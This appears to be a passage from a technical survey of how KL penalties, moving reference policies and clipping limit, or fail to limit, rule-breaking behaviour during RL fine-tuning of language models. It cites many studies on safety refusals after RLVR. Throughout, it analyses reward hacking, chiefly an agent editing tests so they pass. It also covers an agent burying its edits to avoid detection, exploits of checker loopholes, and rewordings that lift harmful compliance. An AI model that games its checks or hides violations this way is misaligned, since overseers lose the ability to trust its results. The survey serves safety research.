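Every guarantee in this section compares the agent with its expert. If an expert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it gets through 10,000 steps without one only 37 per cent of the time, and an agent that matches this exactly has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that high-stakes applications should have an expert who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

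Fatigue is harder to fit into the theory. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same state. The pessimistic imitator allows the demonstrator's behaviour to depend on the whole history, so its list can include a programmer who gets careless after 50 questions. But the carelessness then counts as part of the demonstrator's policy, so a KL budget keeps the agent close to the careless decisions too.

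An expert who gets worn down by questions also violates the fairness condition that the theorem on rare events assumes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* calls a setting fair if the responses of the environment and the demonstrator don't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions, but a worn-down expert's responses do. The short proof about KL budgets still holds because it doesn't use fairness.

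Sometimes the expert can't tell whether an action is acceptable, as when a programmer has to approve a change of 5,000 lines. An automated checker can take over some of this work. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital that allows at most 5 per cent of its language model's released answers to fail a rule-based check. Their system releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold. For each possible threshold, it keeps a running score that rises with each pass and falls with each failure. It then uses the most permissive threshold whose score is too high to be plausibly due to luck.

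Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the failure rate among released answers stays within the limit plus a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. This holds at every point in the run, even as RL updates the model, provided the link between confidence and failure doesn't drift too much. They point out that the guarantee covers only failures the checker can detect. If the checker just runs the tests, any answer that passes because the model edited the tests is counted as a success.

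### An agent with a reason not to ask

Queries take up an expert's time, so designers have reason to discourage them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent could get zero reward for episodes it leaves unfinished, which encourages it to act whenever its budget allows. This is fairly safe when the reference is the pessimistic imitator. In the two-model example, an agent that avoids asking can only go left or right, and both models sometimes take each of those actions. If the kept models have no action in common, the agent can't proceed without the expert, however much reward it would gain.

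Penalising interventions has no such safeguard. Suppose a trainer adds an intervention penalty of 2 to the running example, where editing the tests earns 1 more than any other action. If the programmer notices 90 per cent of obvious edits, an obvious edit gains the agent an average of 1 − 1.8, or −0.8. If the programmer notices only 5 per cent of edits buried in a large change, a buried edit gains it an average of 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. The agent would learn to bury its edits, and the intervention rate would fall just as it does when an agent really improves.

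## What happens to the reference when RL runs for thousands of steps?

The limits discussed so far assume a fixed reference policy and restrict how far an agent may move from it. In the long runs that train reasoning models, developers often replace the reference, weaken the penalty for moving away from it until it has little effect, or drop both. They do this mostly to improve the model's skill, since a model can't learn to write much longer chains of reasoning while staying close to one that writes short ones. But these changes also weaken or remove the protection for any constraint that depended on the old reference.

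### Weakening, replacing or dropping the penalty

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 10,400-step RL run that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, on problems with checkable answers. The developers used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, the more readable model that followed, used the same coefficient and replacement schedule.

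A coefficient of 0.001 gives little protection even before the reference is first replaced. As shown earlier, a reward advantage of less than 0.01 is enough at that coefficient to overturn the reference's preference for repairing the code. A long run also gives rare actions many chances to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. If each answer had included a chance to edit the tests, an agent that still behaved like the reference would have edited them about 530 times, and the reward could have reinforced each edit.

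In *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller coefficient, 0.0001, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that a small penalty kept the model's outputs varied and its training stable, but that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, which shrank the policy updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the agent and cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients.

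The way GRPO estimates the divergence may partly explain how a term with such a small coefficient can dominate. For each sample, GRPO computes x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference's probability divided by the agent's. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.0001, and training has swapped the two. Each sample of the token that is now likely adds about 8.2 to the estimate. A rare sample of the other token adds nearly 10,000, and even at a coefficient of 0.0001 that cancels the whole reward for a correct answer. The estimate is right on average, but individual samples can cause large spikes.

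The NVIDIA model improved by 14.7 per cent on mathematics, 13.9 per cent on coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles, according to the report's headline figures. The resets evidently did not prevent these gains, but the experiment doesn't show how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's state and the team sometimes changed the data, the reward or the number of samples at the same time.

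During the third stage of training in the same run, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, which suggests that the penalty for departing from the reference policy did little to restrain it. The team corrected this by changing the reward to penalise answers that did not end properly. They could do so because the fault was visible in the length of the responses, and they would not have made such a correction for a forbidden action that nobody was measuring.

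In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL term. They reasoned that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the original, but a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 per cent on the same competition exam, compared with 30 per cent for their plain GRPO baseline. They attribute the gain to changes in clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong answers. They don't report the effect of removing the penalty separately, so we can't tell from this result whether removing it helped.

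The two teams also started from different models. Yu and colleagues used a pretrained model with no instruction training, while the NVIDIA team used one that could already write coherent reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to the first kind of model, because the second already has useful behaviour to preserve. Similarly, staying close to the starting model cannot preserve a prohibition that the model never learned.

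*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also removes the KL term. Papers from 2026 still build on the DAPO objective, including *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* and *Beyond Sparse Rewards*. Lambert reports that the penalty remains common in RLHF, while some recipes for RLVR and agents drop it. Replacing the reference has a longer history in RL generally. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so at regular intervals and calls this standard practice for policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO.

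### How small steps add up

When the reference moves, the distance from the original can grow much faster than the individual updates suggest. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an update moves the mean by s and leaves σ alone, the divergence between the old and new policies is

KL = s² / (2σ²).

An update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by about 0.14σ. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by about 14σ, and the KL from the starting policy is 100 nats. Adding up the individual divergences would give only 1 nat. The KL from the starting policy grows with the square of the number of updates because it is proportional to the square of the shift.

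The sum would be about right if each update moved the policy in a random direction, because the shifts would partly cancel. But a reward that consistently favours one behaviour pushes the policy the same way every time, so the shifts accumulate.

If training reaches the penalised optimum before each reference reset, every phase multiplies the odds of an action by the same factor, exp(reward advantage/β). After k phases, the policy is the same as the optimum for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/k. The table follows the running example with β = 1, which keeps edits at 0.027 per cent if the reference is never reset.

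| Phases completed | Rate of edits | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.12 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 99.7% | 0.002 | 9.2 |

The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds about 0.12 nats, and it is tiny again by the point in training when the agent almost always edits the tests. A team can cheaply keep the original model to measure divergence from it, even after they stop using that model in training.

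DeepSeek-R1-Zero's schedule divides the run into 26 intervals of 400 steps. If training had reached the optimum in every interval, the effective coefficient at the end would have been about 0.00004. Training probably stops well short of the optimum in 400 steps, so the policy likely drifted less than it would have with a coefficient that small.

#### Wider clipping bands

PPO-style clipping also uses a moving reference, which *DAPO* refreshes at every sampling step. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old token probability from 1.2 to 1.28 because they were concerned that the usual limit holds back useful rare actions. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. The higher limit gives the model more room to explore, but it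 applies equally to unwanted rare actions.

As calculated earlier, an action that reaches the upper edge of the usual band at every update needs 47 updates to go from a probability of 0.0001 to above one half. The next table shows how many refreshes this takes under three published recipes.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Upper edge of the band | Refreshes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | none | 1.28 | 35 |
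| Scaling Up RL | 0.0001 | 1.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage | 0.001 | 11 | 4 |

The actual counts may differ from these, because an action's probability may rise more slowly or overshoot the band. In *DeepSeek-R1*, one batch of samples serves 16 training steps, so four refreshes take only 64 steps. The developers chose the wide band because a narrow one removed the learning signal from many tokens and lowered performance. They warn, however, that too wide a band can make training unstable.

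DeepSeek-R1's second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. They also trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. If the model learned restraint from this safety reward, resetting the reference would not remove it.

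### Moving the reference on purpose

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that a fixed reference can itself cause over-optimisation. They studied DPO and two related methods, which learn from pairs or labelled examples of good and bad answers without sampling new ones. DPO is meant to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In practice, both often become less likely during training, and the lost probability moves to answers that are not in the data.

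They suspect that the shape of the loss makes this hard to reverse. Once the model separates the two answers much more clearly than the reference does, the loss becomes nearly flat. Updating the reference restarts the comparison from the model's current behaviour. Their soft update blends the model's parameters into the reference at every step, and their hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the model after a set number of steps.

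The blending can be fast. When the agent's weight is 0.6, which is in the range that worked well for Gorbatovski and colleagues' smallest model, the original parameters make up only about 0.01 per cent of the reference after ten steps. The researchers acknowledge that this loosens the limit on distance from the starting model, and argue that moving away is beneficial if it improves the results.

Updating the reference during training raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 9.5 points over ordinary DPO on a general benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. At the same KL divergence from the original model, models with a moving reference also scored higher on qualities including correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. That second comparison used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 150 provocative prompts, and it measured average quality rather than how often answers broke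 a prohibition.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the original model but use it to correct the agent's answers. The original model receives the question and the agent's answer, with instructions to correct mistakes and copy everything else. They then train the agent to predict the corrected version as well as to earn reward. A good answer comes back almost unchanged, so the constraint is strongest when the agent's writing deteriorates.

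They compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Under the fixed penalty, both KL and reward levelled off early. Without a constraint, reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, reward kept rising while KL from the original model grew steadily. In a separate comparison on four coding benchmarks, adding the refiner to DAPO raised the average score by 30.8 per cent in relative terms.

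The refiner protects coherence much better than it would protect a prohibition. Ma and colleagues discard any correction that doesn't earn a higher reward than the agent's own answer, because the original model sometimes makes a good answer worse. In the running example, if the agent edits the tests and the original model changes the edit back into a repair, the repair earns 1 less than the edit, so the method discards it and the agent doesn't receive the correction.

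#### Keeping both anchors

Standard RLHF often combines a KL penalty toward the starting model with clipping toward the current one. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how the two interact. They combine both in a single objective that reduces to a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. They report better alignment and stability than standard RLHF and online preference learning.

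A simplified version, with an ordinary KL penalty toward each policy, makes it clear what the fixed anchor adds. Let β₀ be the coefficient for the original policy and β₁ the coefficient for the current one, and suppose each update reaches its optimum. If fₜ is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of an action have risen after t updates, then

fₜ₊₁ = (β₁fₜ + reward advantage) / (β₀ + β₁).

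The increase in the log-odds of an edit over the reference policy settles at the reward advantage divided by β₀. The penalty toward the current policy, weighted by β₁, only slows the approach to that value. In the running example with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 9, edits rise to 0.027 per cent and stay there. If we set β₀ to zero and keep β₁ at 9, edits reach 87 per cent after 100 updates and continue to rise.

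A fixed anchor thus gives a long run a stable end point, but where that point lies depends on the coefficient and the reward.

### What long training leaves intact

Moving references allow a lot of drift, but the best evidence suggests that RL damages a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Their RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. To compare the two methods fairly, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

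As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lost much more on those benchmarks to reach similar performance on the new task. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on the old benchmarks.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, they trained a network to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd and tracked how well it still recognised clothing. KL(original||trained), measured only on the new task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. KL in the opposite direction explained 93 per cent, total variation 80 per cent, and measures of weight change at most 58 per cent. In the language models, KL explained 71 per cent, which is still a strong relationship, though other causes may also contribute.

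Two experiments support the idea that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. In the first, the researchers calculated which set of correct labels lay closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The second compared four training methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of training on wrong answers. Methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the original model, whether or not they also used wrong answers. On-policy RL can reinforce only what the model already produces, while supervised data can pull the model toward text it would never have written.

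#### The closest policy can still break the rule

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that when rewards are pass-or-fail, policy gradient training with no penalty converges, under idealised conditions, to the always-passing policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. This partly answers the earlier question of which always-passing policy an agent learns once the penalty is gone.

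On the hard bug from earlier sections, the always-passing policy closest to the reference keeps the reference's ratio of 100 repairs to each test edit, so it edits the tests about 1 per cent of the time. If the reference can never repair the bug, the closest passing policy edits the tests every time. The theorem only compares policies that earn full reward, and in that case all of them break the rule.

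Real runs may not find the closest policy either. If they did, different correct answers would keep their relative frequencies. But Yu and colleagues found that early GRPO and PPO runs quickly lost variety, with some groups of sampled answers becoming nearly identical. Some variety naturally disappears with the wrong answers, but near-identical answers suggest that training also concentrated on a few of the correct ones, and which ones survive could depend partly on chance. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they did not test very large models, or RL methods that reuse samples from older versions of the policy.

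The direction of the divergence matters here too. Like a cloning loss, KL(original||trained) is a natural measure of whether old skills remain, but it is barely affected by new behaviour that the original avoided. A team could see a small value, correctly predict almost no loss of skill, and still miss a large change in the violation rate. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* covered knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, but none measured how often a model took an action it had previously avoided.

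#### A frozen model and an unsafe robot

In one robotics study, training affected skill and constraint differently even though the original network did not change. In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with robot models that turn camera images, an instruction and random noise into a short sequence of movements. They froze the model and trained a small second network to choose the noise. The noise is usually drawn from a standard normal distribution. By choosing it instead, the second network steers the robot toward some of the movements that the model can already produce.

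In simulation, this raised one model's success rate from 50.6 to 95.8 per cent, and that of another, which had seen only one demonstration per task, from 40.4 to 71.2 per cent. The most successful method in these tests could choose noise far from the normal distribution without causing problems in the simulator. On real robots, Lu and colleagues associated such noise with unsafe motions and emergency stops. For physical robots, they recommend a more conservative method that fits the noise to successful attempts.

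Freezing the weights preserved the mapping from noise to movement, but not how often the robot made each movement. A KL limit on the noise would help in principle, because when a model turns noise into movement in a fixed way, the KL between the new and old movements can never exceed the KL between the new and old noise. Such a limit would still allow rare dangerous movements to become more common, just as a KL budget does for edits to the tests. The evidence from real robots is also an association rather than a controlled comparison of noise limits, so other features of the method that succeeded in simulation may have contributed to the unsafe motions.

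### Does a stricter start make later training safer?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model especially close to its reference at first, to compensate for moving the reference later, can backfire. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. They then froze a copy of each version as its new reference, trained the version online against the average score of three small reward models, and tracked its true accuracy on school mathematics problems.

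Their measure of damage adds up how far the proxy reward exceeds true accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so measured reward hacking was greatest after the strictest initial training. Sahoo and colleagues propose that strict training makes a model's answers less varied, which gives the model fewer ways to improve during online training and leads it to exploit disagreements among the reward models faster.

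The evidence for this is weak. Each β has only one reported result, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The online penalty also grew with β, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the initial training.

The proposed mechanism also fits the measurements poorly. All three models began the online phase with almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their outputs are), about 0.81 to 0.82. The strictest model gained a little entropy during online training, but under that mechanism it should have lost the most. Sahoo and colleagues also state a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but their proof derives the opposite.

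Another problem with the damage score is that dividing by a starting value hugely inflates the result when that value is close to zero. For the smallest β, the gap between proxy and true reward fell as low as minus 3 million. The formula would give about that figure if measured accuracy started at zero and later reached 36 per cent. Since the score does not count negative gaps, a near-zero start could have made the least strict model look safe regardless of how its reward models behaved.

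The study therefore doesn't establish that strict initial training increases reward hacking, but its design illustrates a simpler reason not to rely on a strict start. The online phase uses the DPO-trained model as its new reference, so its objective doesn't include the earlier reference. How closely the model followed that earlier reference affects only where the online phase begins.

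## Do safety behaviours survive RL on mathematics, code and other tasks?

Chat models usually learn to refuse harmful requests before developers train them further on mathematics or code. That later training may contain no harmful requests, so its reward neither favours nor penalises refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song et al., 2025) concludes that RLVR leaves a model's safety guardrails intact. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) reports that more reasoning went with more unsafe answers in every model family it compared. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because much of the second study compares ways of using a model rather than the same model before and after RL.

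### A bound based on covariance

Cho and colleagues treat a model as first choosing a "token path", or general course for its answer, and then filling in the words. They assume that each path r has fixed probabilities g(r) of giving a correct answer and s(r) of giving a safe one, and that training changes only how often the model takes each path. The optimum under a KL penalty is then the usual tilted distribution, which weights each path's reference probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

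Their main theorem limits how far the average safety rate on a prompt can move:

change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where the covariance and the average both run over the reference's paths. The proof actually gives an equality. In the running example at β = 0.1, w is 22,026 for editing the tests and 1 for repairing the code. The average of w is 3.2 and the covariance is −2.2, so safety falls by 0.69, which matches the 69 per cent rate of edits calculated earlier.

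If success and safety are statistically independent across the reference policy's paths, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, whatever the value of β. Cho and colleagues expect a well-designed verifiable reward to achieve this independence, for instance by giving no reward outside the target task.

When independence fails, they prove that the change is at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the optimal policy and the reference. In the running example this bound is about 69, which is uninformative because a safety rate can't change by more than 1. The bound is loose because the proof drops the standard deviation of safety, s, under the reference. Multiplying √χ² by that standard deviation, which is 0.01 here, lowers the bound to 0.69.

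The worst-case bound is useless at the coefficients used in the experiments. Cho and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001. If one path succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time and another 90.0 per cent, the optimal policy at β = 0.0001 multiplies the ratio of the first path's probability to the second's by 22,026, compared with the reference. It therefore puts nearly all its probability on the most successful path. If the reference took that path 1 per cent of the time, χ² is about 99 and the bound is about 10. Any theoretical reassurance therefore has to come from the independence assumption.

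That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where almost every answer is harmless and there is little safety to lose. It is harder to apply to a harmful request. If every answer to the request earns zero reward, the covariance is zero and the theorem predicts no change, but only on the assumption that the policy reaches the penalised optimum on that prompt. When harmful requests never appear in training, the objective has no term for them, so every way of answering them is equally optimal. The trained network's answers then depend on how weight changes learned from mathematics affect those answers, which only an experiment can show.

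### Six models before and after RLVR

Cho and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR with the models they started from. They had trained three of the six themselves, and others had released the rest. Five of the six runs used mathematics and one used code. The researchers also tested two released models that had learned reasoning by supervised fine-tuning.

The safety tests used 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and 418 from four smaller sets covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical danger and other harmful questions. One automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmfulness, and a second labelled it as harmful or not.

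On average, the harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR (95 per cent interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning (22.7 to 26.7). The next table gives the second judge's results for each pair of models on BeaverTails, the largest set.

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
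| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

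The average fall in the harmful rate after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs in the first two rows. Their shared starting model gave harmful answers to about 60 per cent of the test prompts, so it had few safety behaviours to preserve. The other four runs raised the harmful rate across all five prompt sets by about 2.4 points on average. The largest rise on BeaverTails, from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, is nearly four times the standard error of the difference. That model's rates on the four smaller sets changed by at most 2.5 points.

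Even the large falls may not mean the model refused more often. In the REINFORCE++ run, the second judge's harmful rate on BeaverTails fell by 24.6 points, but the first judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The second judge is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have given harmful requests less substantial replies.

Supervised fine-tuning did much more harm than RL, but it also raised mathematics scores much more. On a competition mathematics exam, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 13.3 to 16.7 per cent after RL, which is one more problem out of 30, while the supervised models reached 60.0 and 53.3 per cent. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Cho and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, so some of the extra harm may come from the supervised models having learned much more. It is also a little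 worrying that the harmful rate on BeaverTails rose by almost 6 points in an RL run that hardly improved the model's mathematics.

The KL penalty probably did little to limit the drift. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 10 nats reduces the objective by 0.001, while a correct answer adds 1. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, and RL reinforces only answers that the model already produces. Either of these facts could explain most of the stability they found.

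### Refusals across the stages of OLMo 3

Latif and colleagues tested twelve released 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 1,200 harmful prompts from the AILuminate benchmark and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real help with the harmful request, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers that did.

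After pretraining alone, the base model had unsafe rates of 39.0 per cent on SORRY-Bench and 35.4 per cent on AILuminate. Its developers then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL, in that order, to train both an Instruct version and a Think version, which reasons at length before answering.

| After this stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
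|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The RL stage had no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, states that removing the term allows less restricted updates and did not cause over-optimisation or instability. The Think model's RL data had about 105,000 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but no safety category. Even so, the model's unsafe rate fell on both benchmarks during RL. The Instruct model's rate fell on one and rose by 0.9 points on the other. That rise may be noise, since Latif and colleagues found a gap of the same size on SORRY-Bench when they tested one checkpoint twice.

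DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions, even though its loss compares the model with a fixed reference. For the Think model, the developers trained OLMo to prefer answers from a large Qwen3 model over answers from a much smaller one. Only about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts came from safety datasets. If the larger model answered harmful prompts more thoroughly rather than more cautiously, DPO would have trained OLMo to do the same. This is only a guess, and the developers' own safety tests showed an improvement after DPO. On those tests, where higher is better, the Think model scored 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after RL.

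Both evaluations do show that the Think model became safer during RL without a KL penalty. The reward may have favoured refusals, though, so this doesn't show that the penalty is worthless. For general chat, another language model scored the quality of each answer, and it may have given polite refusals higher scores than harmful replies.

#### Starting RL from the base model

The remaining five versions, called RL-Zero, came from RL applied directly to the base model. They differ in what the developers trained them on.

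| RL-Zero version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| *Base model, for comparison* | *39.0%* | *35.4%* |

Training on mathematics left the unsafe rate roughly unchanged, about 4 points lower on one benchmark and 4 higher on the other. This is close to what Cho and colleagues' independence assumption predicts. The General version became much less safe than the base model, while training on instruction following made the model much safer. Latif and colleagues caution that the versions differ in both data and objectives. They also tested the base model with plain text and the others in a chat format, which may explain part of their difference from it.

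The base model complies with more than a third of harmful requests, so a penalty for diverging from it could not have produced the low compliance rates in this table.

### When the violation itself earns reward

Independence fails when breaking a rule can raise the score. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned models with RL on number puzzles whose checker had a loophole, and two of them learned to exploit it.

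The results were much worse when supervised fine-tuning before RL included some examples of the exploit. All the models still had exploit rates close to zero when RL began, but they learned to use the loophole within 100 steps. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended with exploit rates above 96 per cent. The share of exploit examples in the fine-tuning data affected both how soon the exploit appeared and how common it became.

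The contaminated data apparently made the exploit just common enough for RL to find and reinforce. A team that tested these models before RL would have seen almost no violations and could easily have concluded they were safe to train.

Rewards for accuracy can also damage honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment that used RL to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The experiment rewarded the model for correctly judging whether statements were true or false. After training, the model called 51.5 per cent of true statements false, up from 38.5 per cent. So even a reward based on checking for correct answers can affect behaviour that a developer wants to keep.

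### A small KL on the wrong prompts

Latif and colleagues also tried to make a model safer with RL. They used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests. They added a KL penalty toward the original VibeThinker, with β = 0.04. During training, they used a system message, which they call a guardrail, to instruct the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed that message for the final test because people who download an open model may not use one.

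Without the guardrail, the trained model's unsafe rate was 15.25 per cent, against 15.44 per cent for the original model. The 95 per cent interval for the change was −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points. Both rates are averages over eight responses to each of 200 prompts and cover the whole response, including any reasoning the user can see. With the guardrail in place, the same run had earned a higher average training reward than either of the other two methods tested. Any good behaviour the model showed under the guardrail evidently did not carry over to ordinary chat.

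The KL penalty was probably too small to hold the model back. The estimated KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.0001 per token from the objective. In an earlier GRPO run on only 30 requests, the model had learned nothing. Latif and colleagues suggest this was because, with the guardrail, all eight sampled answers to a harmful request may be clean refusals with the same reward. GRPO uses only reward differences within such a group, so the model would learn nothing from that request. A larger set should include more groups with differing rewards, but they did not report how often the rewards were identical, so the run on 1,000 requests may have had the same problem.

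The low KL was also poor evidence that the model had stayed the same elsewhere. On 200 competition mathematics problems, correct answers fell from 186 to 176. The trained model left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the original and the other two trained models. The fall in accuracy just misses statistical significance (p = 0.052), but it suggests a change on prompts that the penalty did not cover.

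#### Why the penalty misses other prompts

Latif and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. Let u be a small change in the model's weights. The average KL on the training prompts is then approximately

½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in each direction alters the model's probabilities on those prompts. If a direction barely affects the training prompts, the weights can move a long way in it at almost no cost, even if it greatly affects other prompts.

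For example, suppose a weight change shifts the log-odds of an evenly balanced choice on a mathematics prompt by 0.1 and lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by 5. The KL on the mathematics prompt, the only one of the two that a training log would contain, is about 0.00125 nats. A model that refused the harmful request 99 per cent of the time would now refuse it 40 per cent of the time, and the KL there is about 2.1 nats.

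Training on many problems at once may make this more likely. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a result by Ding (2026) on RLVR without answer labels. As the number of training problems grows, the model changes more slowly on each one, but a direction that the problems share through the weights still grows at the same rate. The same paper cites evidence that refusals learned on harmful prompts during GRPO safety training can spread to harmless ones, so cautious behaviour can carry over too.

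Pinsker's inequality turns a KL limit into a limit on the unsafe rate, but only for the prompts and system message used to measure the KL. Even then, a small per-token KL can be misleading because it adds up over a response. Responses in the GRPO run averaged up to about 790 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token comes to 1.5 nats per response. If the same KL applied in ordinary chat, it would allow an unsafe rate of 15.4 per cent to rise to about 93 per cent.

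#### Different behaviour from the same weights

A model's safety can also change a great deal without training. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns visible reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues measured how often the final answers were unsafe in each mode.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
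| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference was statistically significant for the three smaller models but not quite for the largest (p = 0.0535). A refusal in the final answer doesn't help much if the visible reasoning already contains harmful instructions. When the judge counted harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer, turning on thinking raised the rate of harmful responses by 5 to 13 points at every model size.

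Rewording the requests had a far larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1 per cent of SORRY-Bench's requests as originally worded, but 91.5 per cent under the most effective of 20 rewordings. If this model were the reference policy, an agent with zero KL divergence from it on every prompt would still comply with nearly all of the reworded requests.

These fixed-weight comparisons are good evidence that reasoning can make answers less safe, but not that RL does, since no RL takes place between the two measurements. OLMo's Think version has a higher unsafe rate than its Instruct version, but that isn't evidence that RL makes answers less safe either, because the developers trained the two on different data from the supervised stage onwards. Latif and colleagues come closest to measuring RL itself when they compare OLMo's DPO and RL stages, and the unsafe rate mostly fell between those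 stages.

### Limiting the weights instead

One way to cover prompts absent from training is to limit the movement of the weights themselves. Latif and colleagues did this with anchored weight decay, which pulls the model back toward its starting weights at every update:

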